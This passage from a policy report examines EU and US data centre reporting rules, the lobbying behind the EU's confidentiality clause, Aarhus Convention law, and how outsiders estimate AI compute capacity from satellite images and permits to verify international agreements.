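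The label's renewable energy figures should be read with even more care. Reporting sites reported a renewable share of 86%, almost twice that of the EU's electricity. About 70% of that came from guarantees of origin, certificates that producers can sell separately from the electricity. Mereu points out that a site can run on coal or gas at night and still claim to be green if it buys enough certificates over the year.

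The basic indicator in the July draft has no time-matching requirement, but the draft also included a stricter indicator, which requires certificates from new plants that generate power at about the time the site uses it. Comparing the two shows how much of a site's claim depends on the weaker rule. Neither indicator shows how much pollution the site's demand causes for people downwind of a power station.

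A change to the PUE measurement will affect the grades too. Under the July draft, operators would measure computing energy at the racks, so wiring losses would no longer count as computing. This would raise, and so worsen, reported PUE values, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. For example, if a site with a PUE of 1.20 loses 2% of its computing energy in the wiring, its reported PUE would rise to 1.22. The new figure would be more accurate, but not comparable with the old one.

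Data centres may soon have to meet legal limits on the same figures. According to Mereu, the Commission is considering a maximum PUE of 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030, and of 1.3 by design for new ones, which would also have to achieve 1.4 within three years of opening. The maximum WUE would be 0.4. Mereu expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the Commission plans only to propose them then. A public consultation is open until 14 December 2026.

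Operators will then have much more reason to report flattering figures. The Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), which summarises a second study for the Commission, recommends at least one more round of data collection and plausibility checks. Those checks would catch typing errors, but not a careful exaggeration. Auditing is only an option for the 2028 review, more than a year after the first labels. Auditing a sample of large sites before then would be better. Auditors could use the records of meters and measuring points that operators already have to keep for at least 10 years.

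### American rules and proposals

In the US, New Jersey passed a reporting law in 2026, while S. 4213, H.R. 6984 and H.R. 10950 are still bills in Congress. The two California bills described earlier and the list that the AI Now Institute wants authorities to adopt take quite different approaches from the EU.

| Scheme | Status | Who reports | What they report | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Law since 2024 | Sites from 500 kW | 24 indicators | Yearly |
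| California AB 1577 | Bill | Sites from 500 kW | Energy data | Monthly |
| California AB 2619 | Bill | Sites that seek or renew a business licence | Forecast water use, then actual use | At each renewal |
| AI Now's list | Proposal | Sites that need permits | Electricity, including any use above the utility's commitment | Monthly |

AB 2619 has the best enforcement mechanism because a site needs its licence to operate, so the authority doesn't have to find the site first. The EU scheme covers more, with energy, water, heat and equipment all on a single form, but it relies on each country to find and punish operators that don't report.

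Monthly figures are more useful than yearly ones to a utility or a water company because they show the summer peak. They are also easy to produce, since most large customers get a monthly bill.

None of the four would provide everything an independent assessor needs to estimate a site's effects on air and water. The EU form comes closest:

| What an assessor needs | What the EU form asks for | What is missing |
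|---|---|---|
| Running hours of generators | Energy from backup generators | Dates, and which engines ran |
| Hourly electricity load | Yearly total | Any pattern within the year |
| Water use on the peak day | Yearly total | The peak |
| Source of the water | Drinking water, separately from the total | The river, aquifer or supplier |
| Exhaust measurements | Nothing | Emissions per kilowatt-hour |

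The energy figure is as useful as the running hours for estimating a generator's yearly emissions. To assess short episodes of poor air quality, the assessor would also need the dates the generator ran.

Asking operators more questions would not necessarily produce better answers. In a survey of nine operators for the European Commission's study, about 40% needed less than two hours to report and another 40% needed more than eight. Eight hours is a small burden for a company with a 100 MW site, but a noticeable one for a firm with a single server room. The EU could require much more from sites above, say, 20 MW and less from smaller ones. Only 55 sites in the first reporting round were above 10 MW, so regulators could check each one individually.

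Some measurements should also come from someone other than the operator. The electricity supplier and the water company could send their meter readings directly to the database. The operator would then report only what happens inside the facility, such as the split between computing and cooling. PUE would still depend partly on the operator's own figures, but the electricity and water totals, which matter most to the neighbours, would not.

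### Chips and training

The EU form does not cover how many AI chips a site has, which chip models it uses, or how much of the chips' time goes to training. Neither do the main provisions of the two California bills or AI Now's list. Separate duties to report training runs to AI regulators apply to model developers rather than data centre operators.

The EU form includes server capacity, but the measure uses a benchmark for ordinary servers, and operators may estimate it by looking up the part number of the central processor. According to the European Commission's study, the measure may not capture the performance of GPU-based servers. The operator of a site full of Nvidia's latest chips could therefore report a modest server capacity.

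Power and energy figures are more informative. If the site holds only AI chips, its power rating gives a rough range for how many there are, as in the 100 MW example. The yearly energy figure also sets an upper limit on how much computing the site did. The 610 million kilowatt-hours in that example would be enough for about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 16 bits, or more than 50 on Rubin chips at 8 bits. The site may also have done no training, if it spent the whole year running models for customers.

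Data traffic is a poor way to tell training from inference, because the answers a site sends to customers add up to very little data. If an average answer takes up 6 kilobytes, a billion answers a day come to about 2 petabytes a year, or 0.002 exabytes. Operators report traffic in exabytes, and a single customer that stores video could easily send more than that. Unusually low traffic would still be a weak sign that a large site is not serving the public. Operators have asked the Commission to drop some of the traffic indicators as redundant, and the study recommends reconsidering any that are not directly relevant to energy efficiency and sustainability.

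Adding the model and number of AI chips would take two fields. A company that runs its own servers already keeps an inventory for insurance and repairs. A colocation operator would have to ask its tenants, as it already does for server capacity. The split between training and inference is much harder to report, because only the company that schedules the jobs knows it, it can change every hour, and no meter at the site boundary can confirm it.

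## What documents show about secrecy, and the arguments for it

Article 5(5) of the EU's 2024 regulation makes every figure that operators report about an individual data centre confidential. Drafts, lobbying submissions and an internal email show how the clause became law.

### How the clause entered EU law

The regulation fills in the details of a 2023 directive on energy efficiency. The directive requires data centre operators to publish specified figures about their sites, including energy and water use, except where the law protects a trade secret. The European database would publish only totals.

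The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a draft dated 11 December 2023, followed the same plan of showing governments and the Commission everything and the public only totals. The draft had no confidentiality paragraph. It described the database entries as figures "made public by the reporting data centres", which implies that anyone could already find them elsewhere.

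The missing paragraph mattered because an authority may have to release unpublished information on request. Under the draft, a journalist could have asked for one site's water use, and the authority would have had to judge that request on its merits.

Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to this in early 2024. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, a joint investigation with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes DigitalEurope's concern about "access requests from competitors and NGOs". Both submissions proposed the same amendment, which would classify all information on individual data centres as confidential. Microsoft wanted it to bind national authorities as well as the Commission.

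*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that the final text of March 2024 included the amendment almost word for word. Yet in the text's opening paragraphs, the European Commission still expects operators to "make public" the same figures that Article 5 tells authorities to keep secret. The clause also covers everything on the form, including a site's name, owner and municipality, which are hardly trade secrets.

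| Text | Figures for a named site |
|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Operators publish them, except trade secrets |
| December 2023 draft | No special rule, so authorities judge each request |
| March 2024 regulation | Confidential |
| March 2026 draft | Confidential, except what appears on the new label |

In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all figures for individual sites, according to Schmidt and Joyner. The Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An anonymous EU official said the Commission had analysed the feedback and adopted a text reflecting it. A Commission spokeswoman later rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting", according to The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*.

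The December draft only partly supports the Commission. The Commission never planned to publish site figures itself, but the ban on releasing them was new. The matching text is strong evidence of who wrote the clause but weaker evidence of why the Commission accepted it, since officials may have found the argument convincing. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. This is hard to reconcile with an amendment that did not distinguish confidential information from the rest.

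In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to "delete Microsoft's amendment" (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was then revising the regulation to introduce its A to G label. The March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2026), keeps the clause but exempts the label's information "in the form in which it appears on the label". So residents would see a site's grade for water efficiency, but not how many litres it used. Linklaters lists no change to the clause among the main revisions in the July draft.

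The version the Commission proposed in September still withholds each site's actual power, water and heat figures, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). Secrecy may also spread to national law. AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the lobby group Bitkom have asked Germany to treat site figures as business secrets, citing "harmonization" with the EU rules.

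Totals are a poor substitute for figures on each site, even for studying the industry as a whole. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Commission figures showing that data centres used 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025. It also cites increases of 26% in power use and 52% in water use, based on incomplete data. Without figures for each site, outsiders can't tell how much of these increases comes from data centres using more and how much from more data centres reporting.

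### The Aarhus Convention's test

The main legal objection to the clause comes from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. The EU joined it in 2005 and applies it through a directive for national authorities and a regulation for its own institutions. An authority that receives a request for a site's figures has to work through four steps:

1. It decides whether the figures are environmental information. The directive's definition covers energy, and the state of water, so a site's electricity and water use almost certainly qualify.
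2. It decides whether the law protects the figures' confidentiality in order to safeguard a legitimate economic interest.
3. If so, it weighs that interest against the public's interest in disclosure. It must interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly.
4. If the information concerns emissions into the environment, it can't refuse on commercial grounds at all.

The treaty treats emissions differently because they leave the company's property. A firm has a reasonable claim to keep its production methods secret, but a much weaker claim to hide what it puts into other people's air. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that under EU rules, the public interest in emissions information overrides commercial interests.

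In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the third step in *Stichting Natuur en Milieu*, a Dutch case about pesticide residues on lettuce. It held that authorities must weigh the interests in each case, even if a national legislature has set general criteria to help them. A rule that makes every figure from every site confidential looks hard to defend under that judgment.

The court defined emissions in two pesticide cases in 2016, *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland* and *Bayer CropScience*. It rejected the argument that only releases from industrial installations count, and included releases that are foreseeable in normal use. But it also held that information must concern emissions, and that a link to them is not enough. The Greenpeace case then went back to the lower court, which ruled for the Commission in 2018. It found that the documents, which were about the active substance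 glyphosate, did not concern what the finished products release.

None of these cases involved a data centre's electricity or water. The table estimates how the figures on the EU form would fare.

| Figure | Does it concern emissions? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from backup generators | Probably | The engines burn fuel on site, and their exhaust is roughly proportional to the energy they produce |
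| Waste heat | Arguably | EU law on industrial pollution counts heat as an emission |
| Total electricity use | Doubtful | Power stations elsewhere release the pollution, although nearly all the electricity leaves the site as heat |
| Water intake | Probably not | Taking water in is not a release, though discharging it would be |
| Server capacity | No | It describes the equipment |

Campaigners therefore can't count on the emissions rule for electricity and water, which matter most to neighbours. Their better argument is that the clause skips the weighing of interests. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

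The Commission could argue that the clause still lets an authority, in theory, weigh the public interest against secrecy, because it refers to a general EU law on access to documents that allows disclosure when there is an overriding public interest. But the Commission's email told authorities that they had an obligation to keep the figures secret, which leaves them little discretion.

Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states, and a sample from the Commission. The newsroom then complained to the convention's compliance committee. Stanciuc reported that the committee would rule in November on whether the complaint was admissible. Even a win might take years to have any effect, because the committee can't strike down an EU law. ClientEarth's 2008 complaint about access to the EU courts didn't lead to a change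 in the law until 2021.

Someone whose request the Commission refuses can also argue before the EU's General Court that the clause is invalid. Complaining to the European Ombudsman is cheaper, but her recommendations aren't binding. In November 2026 she found that the Commission had wrongly refused access to documents about a mining company's application (European Ombudsman, *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application*, 2026).

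### Secrecy agreements in the US

The US has not joined the convention, and access to local records depends on state law. Much of the secrecy there comes from contracts. A developer looking for land often uses a shell company and a code name, and asks local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before sharing its plans. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that about 80% of the Virginia localities they examined had signed such agreements with data centre companies.

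Developers have a sensible reason for secrecy at the start. If landowners learn that the buyer is Google or Amazon, they will ask for more money, and a rival may bid for the same grid connection. But this reason no longer applies once the developer has bought the land and secured its power. A nondisclosure agreement that continues through the zoning hearing mainly keeps residents from learning who will use the site and how much water it will need.

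The best-known dispute over operating figures took place in The Dalles, a small Oregon city where Google has several data centres. In 2021 *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water the data centres used. The city refused, calling the figures a trade secret. Oregon law protects trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure in the particular case, which is close to the Aarhus test. The county's district attorney ordered the city to release the figures. The city sued the newspaper to block the order, and Google covered the city's legal costs.

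After 13 months the city settled and released ten years of records, which showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years. Google has since published yearly water figures for its individual sites and has continued to expand in The Dalles. The case is only one example, but the supposed trade secret has been public since 2022 with no obvious harm to the company. It also shows a problem with leaving disclosure to individual requests, since few residents could fund a 13-month lawsuit.

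### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for secrecy is that disclosure could weaken a company's competitive position. A site's power rating indicates how much computing it can do, and its yearly energy use indicates how busy it is. Suppose a colocation operator has 100 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.3. If the site uses 800 million kilowatt-hours one year and 460 million the next, its average load has fallen from about 70% to 40%. Customers who see those figures know that the operator has empty space and can press for lower prices. An AI company's rivals might similarly work out when it is short of chips or has begun a large training run.

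Permits and satellite images already reveal much of a site's capacity, but they reveal much less about how heavily the site is used. Rivals would therefore learn something new from a yearly energy figure.

Other industries disclose much more. The EPA has published the hourly output of large American power stations since the 1990s, and their owners still compete. A training run is more sensitive than a power station's output, but a yearly total would reveal little about one. In the earlier 100 MW example, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 86 million kilowatt-hours, or 14% of the computing equipment's energy for the year. Most of that would not appear as an increase, because the chips would otherwise have been doing other work. Hourly figures, however, could show when a run began and ended. The competition argument therefore justifies keeping hourly data secret, but it is much weaker for yearly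 totals.

Security is also a serious concern, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's facilities showed. Details of a site's weak points could help an attacker choose a target. Operators use the EU form to report how much spare power and cooling equipment a site has, and authorities should keep those figures secret. Yearly water use would be little help to a saboteur, and planning files and satellite images already show where most large sites are.

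The Aarhus Convention has a separate exception for public security, and in EU law the emissions rule does not override it. An authority could use that exception to withhold particular figures for particular sites. Article 5(5) relies entirely on commercial interests and doesn't mention security.

Operators also owe confidentiality to their customers. If a site has only one tenant, the site's energy use is the tenant's. If it has two, each can subtract its own use from the total to find the other's. The regulation allows colocation operators to collect their customers' figures anonymously, but anonymity doesn't protect customers at sites with so few tenants.

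Commercial contracts, however, usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a clear duty to publish would not normally force an operator to breach them. Companies already accept such duties elsewhere. SpaceX's stock market filing, for example, disclosed how many GPUs it rents to Anthropic, which reveals far more than a yearly electricity figure would.

Finally, operators might stop reporting. Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that this is its internal view. Some evidence supports it. According to the Uptime Institute (2026), many operators have left out all or part of the required data because they consider it confidential. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) also names confidentiality as one of the main difficulties with reporting.

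But these operators withheld data even though the clause already protected it, and only about a third of data centres reported in the first round. Secrecy evidently has not been enough to make them cooperate. Publication could still reduce reporting further, at least at first. Since reporting is a legal duty, though, the obvious remedy is to fine operators that don't comply. American factories report to a public register under threat of fines, and a government would not normally let them demand secrecy in return for obeying the law.

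Another motive for secrecy is avoiding public opposition. DigitalEurope's submission named not only competitors but also NGOs, which don't compete for customers but can help residents oppose a project. AlgorithmWatch cites an estimate that 48 American projects worth at least $156 billion were blocked or stalled in 2025. Avoiding opposition is valuable to a developer, but it is a poor reason to refuse disclosure under a treaty meant to help the public take part in such decisions.

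### Disclosure in tiers

These arguments apply to some figures and not others, so a single rule for all of them makes little sense. The EU already has two tiers of access. The Commission sees all the data and each government sees the data for its own territory, while everyone else gets totals and, from 2027, labels. Under the regulation, a council or water company next to a site has no right to see the site's data. Governments have no right to see each other's data either, so if a company split a training run between sites in two countries, only the Commission would have the figures for both.

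Delaying publication is the simplest way to make more information public. Old figures are less useful to rivals but still useful to neighbours and researchers, because pumping affects wells and pollution affects lungs over years. The EU scheme already involves a delay, because each report covers the previous calendar year. If the database published the figures in mid-August with the labels, the newest would be more than seven months old and the oldest more than 19. The delay would also give operators and regulators time to correct errors before they damaged a company's reputation.

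The database could also publish ranges, placing each site in a band whose upper limit is 1.5 times its lower limit. The colocation site that used 800 million kilowatt-hours might fall in a band from 675 to about 1,010 million. Rivals would learn only that its load was between 59% and 89%, while residents would still know roughly how much power it used. But a site at the bottom of a band could increase its use by almost half without changing bands. A large fall, such as the one to 460 million, would still be visible.

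Removing names works less well. After the Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou narrowed a request to anonymised figures for each site. These would be valuable for studying how size or cooling affects efficiency, but they would not help a resident who wants to know about a particular site. The largest sites, such as the one that dominates Belgium's figures, would also be easy to recognise without names.

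Accredited researchers could use the data that is too sensitive to publish. Bui's study of oil refineries used confidential census data this way. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, already lets researchers from recognised institutions use confidential business data for approved projects, with checks on their results before publication. A health researcher could combine a site's hourly load with power station data and publish only the estimated harm. Article 5 allows only the totals to be reused for European statistics, so the Commission would have to amend it first.

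The following division would protect most of what operators have good reason to hide:

| Who gets access | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Name, owner, operator and municipality; yearly electricity, water and generator energy; all emissions | Each August, for the previous year |
| Councils, utilities and health officials | Peak electricity and water demand, generator running hours | Monthly |
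| Accredited researchers | Hourly load and other detailed figures, in a secure system | After a year |
| Regulators | Everything, including spare equipment, tenants and chip models | On request |

An operator in unusual circumstances, such as one whose site has a single tenant, could ask to have its yearly electricity figure published as a range. It should have to explain the harm that publishing the exact figure would likely cause, and the regulator should publish the reason for any exception and set an end date. The EU's pollution register already requires a reason for each omission. Applying that rule to data centres would require the operator to justify secrecy, instead of leaving a resident or a local newspaper to challenge it.

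## What can be seen from outside

A large compute facility is easy to see from the air, whatever its operator reports. Outsiders estimate its capacity from satellite photographs, thermal images, permits, utility announcements, company statements and records of chip sales. Epoch AI runs what is probably the most detailed public database of these estimates. It covered 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

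### Recognising a data centre from above

Epoch AI distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: large cooling units with fans on top, either on the roof or beside the walls; a neat row of backup generators along the building; and a substation nearby. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, adds that a similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

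| Size of one pixel | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|
| 10 metres (free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites) | Cleared land, roads and new roofs |
| 50 centimetres | Substations, generators and cooling towers |
| 30 centimetres or less | The small fans on each chiller |

A recent, detailed photograph costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. A residents' group could afford one or two, but probably not a monthly series.

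The search for a data centre usually starts with a written source. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial photographs to check listed addresses and measure the buildings there. According to the paper, an address can be out of date or belong to the wrong building on a campus, and the newest sites may not appear in the images yet.

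### From fans to megawatts

Because a data centre's electricity ends up as heat, the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Then:

IT load = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

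The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

A photograph of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling from these details. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow can remove about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT load would be between 175 and 210 MW, or less if some of the towers are spares.

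Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its model's estimates for both near-perfect. Most estimates are unlikely to be this accurate, since product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

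Its stated error, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is more cautious. With that error, a site estimated at 100 MW probably uses between roughly 71 and 140 MW. If a treaty limited sites to 100 MW, an outsider could be fairly confident of a violation only if the estimate was above 140 MW.

### Abilene, step by step

OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas is a good example because Epoch AI has several kinds of evidence for it:

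1. **Discovery.** The site was already in Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters.
2. **Construction dates.** Satellite images date the first land clearing to about the end of May 2024, and later ones show when each building got its roof.
3. **Documents.** The air permit application for the first two buildings includes blueprints. Crusoe, the developer, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report.
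4. **Cooling.** Close-up photographs show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each. Epoch AI identifies them as air-cooled chillers and uses the model to estimate their capacity.
5. **Chips.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. For 50,000 GB200 chips to need 103 MW, each chip's share of its server must draw about 1.8 kilowatts, which is plausible for this hardware.
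6. **Comparison.** Six sources put the total power of one building, including cooling, at between 139 and 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure.
7. **Status.** Epoch AI then judges which buildings are running. In September 2025, cars stood in neat rows beside the first building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second.

The figures in steps 5 and 6 imply a peak PUE of 1.43. The eight buildings together would therefore need nearly 1,180 MW, above the earlier estimate of 990 MW, which assumed a peak PUE of 1.2.

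Observers can also disagree about when a building counts as open. Cleanview writes that the site energised its first 200 MW in September 2025. Epoch AI counts only the first building from that month and adds the second in late December, so their capacity figures differ by a factor of about two for three months.

### What Oracle later confirmed

Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, wrote in April 2026 that 200 MW was already operational there, which matches two buildings. Epoch AI had counted the third and fourth buildings as operational from 1 April, so its estimate for the site was about twice the true figure. It later moved the date to late May in its *Changelog*. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in photographs from March, but nobody outside could tell whether the chips were installed and running.

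In September an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with a total of 618 MW. This is exactly six times Epoch AI's figure of 103 MW per building. But Epoch AI's figure came from Crusoe, so the match shows that two companies on the same project agree and does not independently test the cooling model.

Epoch AI's current total of 824 MW also includes two buildings that Oracle has not confirmed. Epoch AI dated their opening to early November because Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had the previous September, and it assumed that Building 3 took another seven months to open. Epoch AI's corrected timeline shows that Building 3 took eight months, which would move the date for the last two buildings to late November.

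### A generator permit as evidence of computing power

Counting fans doesn't work at sites such as Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which has no cooling equipment outside its buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the cooling type as unknown. But the campus has diesel generators, and an air permit that lists a site's generators indicates its total power, as in the earlier example of 60 generators.

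Epoch AI concludes from a diesel exhaust permit, filed in May 2026 for Buildings 19 to 32, that New Carlisle will grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 1,920 MW of computing equipment, close to Epoch AI's published projection of 1,925 MW. If Amazon fills the new buildings with its Trainium3 chips, in 2028 the campus would have the computing capacity of about 1.75 million H100s.

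An earlier figure supports this reading of the permit. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reported that the campus would have 30 buildings and draw 2.2 gigawatts, or 73 MW per building, while the permit implies 72 MW for each of 32 buildings. Both figures come from plans rather than meter readings.

An estimate of a site's peak power demand based only on its backup generators can be too low. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres.

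Permits can also reveal a project before its owners announce it. Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW power plant at Abilene five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and the state approved it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

Utilities are another useful source. In 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite photograph of the Colossus 1 site with two substations marked, one of 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third substation of similar size could supply about 150 MW. This agrees with the utility's statement that xAI had requested another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the utility's figure but too wide to be a demanding test.

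### What heat images add

An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines or chillers a site has, but usually not whether they are running. Infrared cameras can show that. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the flight that captured thermal images contradicting the Memphis mayor's count of running turbines at Colossus 1.

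Satellites can now take heat images too. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 metres. That is too coarse to show a single fan but fine enough to distinguish parts of a building. SatVu says an earlier image of an American site showed which chillers and transformers were active. SatVu sells these images, so an independent comparison with the site's meter readings would be more convincing than the company's own description.

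The site in that image mines cryptocurrency, as *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* explains. Its chips turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, so an analyst can't tell from the roof's temperature what the chips are computing. A single image also captures only one moment. Estimating a month's energy use would take many images, by day and night, with corrections for sunshine and wind.

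### Checking announcements against photographs

Photographs are probably most reliable for checking a company's claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared free images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its developer, Khazna. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed earth at the site.

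Later claims were less accurate. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that it had not finished the foundations. The steel frame was not nearly complete until around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its timetable also changed. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

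Residents can use photographs in the same way to check a permit. After the county approved 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1, an image from October 2025 showed 12. This is good evidence that xAI was within the permitted number that day, but residents can't tell from the image how many hours the turbines ran or how much they emitted.

### From power to chips, and from chips to use

Even an accurate figure for a site's power leaves its computing capacity uncertain. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for three sites, including a Chinese one profiled in *Huawei Horinger*.

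| Site | Chips | IT load | Computing capacity in H100s | H100s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

A megawatt at Abilene provides 2.6 times as much computing as one at Horinger, so mistaking one kind of chip for the other would cause a larger error than the factor of 1.4 for power. Satellite images are little help because the chips are indoors. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips take about three months to go from sale to use.

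Outside observers sometimes make mistakes that only an insider can correct. Epoch AI had assumed that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio included five ordinary data centres and a tent full of AI chips. After an industry expert familiar with the project said that those buildings did not hold the chips, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million H100s to 1.0 million.

These methods all estimate what a site could do at full power, but they reveal much less about how it is used. Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret, so outsiders may not even know who is using a site. Because the same chips can do both training and inference, even someone who knows a site's exact capacity can't tell whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

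### Looking for undeclared facilities

In nearly all these examples, the analysts already had a name, an address or at least a county. A treaty inspector would also have to look for sites that nobody has reported. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, five of which a country could use without the consent of the country it suspects.

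| Method | What it would look for | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling units, deliveries of equipment, heat | Nuclear inspectors use satellite images to check what countries declare and to plan visits |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of many GPUs | Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use |
| Customs data | Chip imports beyond what declared sites need | The US checks what buyers do with exported defence equipment |
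| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Banks report suspicious transactions |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbours | The US pays people who report securities fraud |

The precedents show that governments can run such programmes, but none of them involved finding a data centre. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising and suggest that machine learning could help sort satellite data. The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical and describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual", because a detector would need a large set of training images and would have to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of how well such a detector works.

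The results of such a test would have to include false alarms as well as successes. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 20 are undeclared AI data centres. A detector that finds 90% of the data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would flag 18 data centres and about 1,000 other buildings. Inspectors would have to rule out more than 50 buildings for each data centre they found. Permit files or electricity records could shorten the list, but only in countries where inspectors can get them.

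Smaller sites are harder to identify from their power use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW, and over 80% of the industry's power went to work other than AI, so a 6 MW site would not stand out. The computing that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need only 2.3 MW two years later. Small sites matter because developers are getting better at training one model across several of them.

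*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources as supplements to its six main layers of verification, because neither could settle the question alone and a determined state could get around them. This seems fairer than Wasil and colleagues' optimism about infrared, at least for a treaty between rivals. Inspectors can still use a suspicious photograph to decide where to go. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centres may be enough within one country, where companies are less able to deceive the government.

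Epoch AI estimates that it has located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, based on a comparison of the capacity at its sites with an estimate from chip sales. Much of the rest is probably in older sites or in ones below 100 MW, most of which the database leaves out. But an undeclared facility would also be part of the remainder, and more photographs would not necessarily reveal it.

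Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, alongside any monitoring of data centres. Fewer than 20 plants are needed to make advanced AI chips, so counting the chips as they leave is much easier than searching a country for the data centres where they end up.

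## Tests of chip location by signal delay

Counting chips at the factory shows a government how many were made, but not where they go after the first sale. Buyers can resell them, and some end up in countries where US law forbids sending them. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). One way to locate a chip would be to send it a message over the internet and time the reply.

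### Why satellite positioning doesn't work

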